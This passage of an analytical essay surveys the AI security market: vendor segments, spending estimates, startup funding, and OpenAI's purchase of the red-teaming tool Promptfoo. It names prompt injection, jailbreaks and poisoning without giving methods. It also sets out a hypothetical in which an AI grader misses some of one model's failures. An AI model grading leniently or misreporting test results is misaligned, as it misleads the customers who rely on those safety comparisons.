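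Zeltser found that established vendors had moved first into the areas most like their existing business. Companies that already checked code, such as Snyk and Checkmarx, began checking AI-written code. Cloud security companies such as Wiz covered the computing platforms that models run on, and data security companies such as BigID and Cyera covered training data.

A tool that controls who can reach the training data keeps strangers from poisoning it, but it would probably not detect poisoning by the resentful labellers from the survey by Grosse and colleagues, because they were supposed to have access.

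Startups had more opportunity in areas where the asset to be secured was new. Zeltser lists four: the live data that passes through a model, the software that directs agents, the agents' logins, and the model itself. Startups and established vendors compete in all four. More than one in ten products in the catalogue had already changed owners.

Care expects larger products to absorb much of what remains. He told Zorz that model scanning, AI bills of materials and most posture management would become features of cloud security, data security or software development tools. He expects gateways and model providers' own guardrails to replace products that only detect prompt injection. He thinks the category that will survive is products that decide, while an agent is working, what it may do and for whom.

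If Care is right, the AI security product most likely to remain separate is a form of access control. McKinsey's *Securing the agentic enterprise* makes a compatible forecast, arguing that new kinds of product drove earlier growth in cybersecurity but that the next phase will come from rebuilding existing ones, such as login management. HiddenLayer's investors have bet $100 million that an independent company can still do well. Both they and Care may be right, because HiddenLayer is moving towards the agents that he expects customers to pay for.

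### How much of this protects the model?

Gartner has no segment for securing the model itself, but its other segments give a rough range for that spending. The high end is $2.1 billion, which is the 2026 forecast without AI usage control and governance platforms, since those deal mainly with staff behaviour and the rules a company must follow. The low end is some part of the $508 million for AI application security, the segment most likely to include guardrails and red teaming, because some of that money must go towards protecting the code around the model.

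Spending on model-level security in 2026 could be anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to about $2 billion, and even $2 billion would be under 0.9% of all security spending. Gartner expects the same segments to have almost the same share in 2027, so next year's figures won't narrow the range much.

Zeltser's catalogue counts what products claim to do, using a grid of eight kinds of AI asset and six security tasks. Each product gets one mark for every combination it covers.

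| Asset | Marks | What the asset includes |
|---|---|---|
| Live data | 244 | Prompts, retrieved documents, the agent's memory |
| Software that directs agents | 212 | Plugins, system prompts, settings |
| Agents' identities | 142 | Logins, keys, permissions |
| The model | 116 | Its parameters, integrity and origin |

The three most common tasks (identifying, protecting and detecting) have 816 marks, so the 116 marks for the model are at most 14% of the total. That share understates model-level security, because a filter against jailbreaks counts under live data. But adding the live-data row would overstate it, because that row also includes products that stop employees from pasting company secrets into a chatbot. A mark shows only that a vendor offers something, not that anyone buys it.

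Almost half the products protect live data. Only nine help a company respond to an attack on its AI, and two help it recover. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for response and recovery products and mostly found promises and general recovery tools with an AI label. Microsoft's interviewers had found the same lack of methods for response and repair in 2020. Zeltser attributes the shortage to these tasks depending more on people than on technology, which would make products for them hard for any software vendor to sell.

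Care found in his 2025 report that most products could detect simple prompt injections and jailbreaks, but few dealt well with attacks that unfold over several steps or arrive through outside documents. Protection against model extraction was also rare, and there were significant gaps in protection against membership inference. (Microsoft, one of the nine vendors Care rated, hosts a copy of the report on its marketing site, but these criticisms hardly flatter any vendor.) Five years after the Microsoft interviews, organisations could easily buy a jailbreak filter but would still have struggled to buy good protection against model theft.

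### Where investors put their money

Investment followed a similar pattern. Mike Privette, whose analysis Zeltser cites, found that AI security accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals over three years but only 3% of the money. The average AI security deal was therefore about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal. His figures include companies that use AI to defend ordinary systems, so companies that protect AI received less than 3%.

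Recent funding rounds are larger. Care counted more than $200 million in disclosed venture funding for generative AI defence in all of 2024. Three deals in 2026 total $240 million: $100 million for HiddenLayer, $40 million for the testing company Gray Swan, and $100 million for Neo Security. SiliconANGLE's *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer* (2026) describes Neo Security's product as a control layer for companies' agents. Much of the new money is therefore going to software that sits between agents and the systems they use.

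The third-quarter funding totals that Care discussed with Zorz, including $1.16 billion for early-stage companies, appear to cover all cybersecurity startups, since Care used them to advise founders whose products have nothing to do with AI. The 50% jump in funding that quarter is therefore not evidence about AI security in particular.

### What the model developers do themselves

Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year making its language model harder to hijack, and 10,000 companies use the model. The work costs $2,000 per company, which the developer recovers through the ordinary price of the model. If each company bought a $50,000 filter instead, analysts would record a market of $500 million. The companies might be no safer with the filters, and could easily be less safe, since a filter vendor, unlike the developer, can't retrain the model.

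As with spam filters, no market estimate includes this in-house work. The work is much more concentrated for language models, because a few developers supply a huge number of customers. The independent market could therefore be small even if the total effort is large. The total is hard to check, because developers rarely disclose how much of their research budget they spend on resisting attackers.

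OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo moves more security testing inside an AI developer. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to create and run agents, so that customers can test for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks and misuse of tools without buying a separate product. The Next Web names Uber and the insurer State Farm, which could both have afforded an independent tester, among Frontier's early customers.

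Developers also pay outside firms to test their models. Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, announced its $40 million funding round in May (Gray Swan, 2026). One of its founders, Zico Kolter, co-wrote the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing. The company says that 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, cite its work. It also says it is trusted by "every major frontier lab", but the announcement names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Gray Swan had just over 20 customers, including ordinary businesses. Few companies train large language models, so a firm that tests the models themselves has few possible clients.

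A developer can teach a model to be more suspicious of instructions in emails, but the developer doesn't know the bank's rules on fees or which suppliers the retailer's agent should write to. Vendors or the customer's own staff will still have to test the whole application with those rules in mind, even if models improve a great deal. The developer may also do little about attacks that mainly harm others, for the reasons Anderson gave about banks and cash machines.

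### When the developer owns the tester

Promptfoo let users test models from more than 60 providers, and none of those providers owned it until OpenAI bought it. *OpenAI buys Promptfoo*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, argues that this neutrality made the tool valuable. The tool's owner now has a commercial interest in how OpenAI's models score against those of its competitors.

Bias could most obviously enter through the grader, the language model that Promptfoo uses to judge whether an attack has succeeded. According to TinyFish, the default grader for red teaming is OpenAI's GPT-5. Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival's model each obey 50 of 1,000 malicious prompts. If the grader missed one in five of the OpenAI model's failures and caught all of the rival's, it would report 40 failures for OpenAI's model and 50 for the rival's, and a customer would conclude that OpenAI's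 was safer. This could happen without cheating, because the grader might be more lenient towards answers in a style like its own. The example is hypothetical, so it is a reason to check the grader but not evidence that it is biased.

OpenAI can also influence which attacks Promptfoo includes. If OpenAI's researchers find a new jailbreak that works on their own model, adding it to the free tool immediately would help criminals as well as testers. Waiting until they have fixed the model is sensible, but the public version would then never include those jailbreaks while they still worked on OpenAI's model. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI was delaying out of caution or self-interest.

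Promptfoo's users have real safeguards. The founders promised to keep the software open source and to keep supporting other companies' models. Anyone can read the tests, add new ones or choose a different grader, and customers can run the tool on their own machines. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was closing its own testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead, so it has a practical reason to maintain the tool. But TinyFish points out that OpenAI has announced no formal separation between the free project and its commercial platform. People who disagree with OpenAI's decisions could copy the code and develop it independently, though they would have to persuade many of the 248 contributors to join them.

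The purchase could still improve security. Webster and D'Angelo expect to gain access to OpenAI's research on its models, which no outside tester could count on. A company that builds an agent on Frontier and would otherwise have skipped testing may now test its agent because testing is included. The conflict of interest matters much less to that company than to one that needs a fair comparison between OpenAI and a competitor.

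*Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by Sacra, which researches private companies, suggests that customers who use several developers' models may switch to neutral testers such as Protect AI. But Protect AI belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI, so it has an interest in what a test finds. Gray Swan earns fees from the developers whose models it evaluates, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Microsoft's venture fund is among HiddenLayer's investors. These ties are weaker than ownership, but they resemble those of the vendor-paid laboratories that Anderson criticised.

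A customer can compare models without a fully independent tester. It can run the same attacks on each model it is considering, use a grader from a company that made none of them, and have its own staff read a few hundred of the answers.
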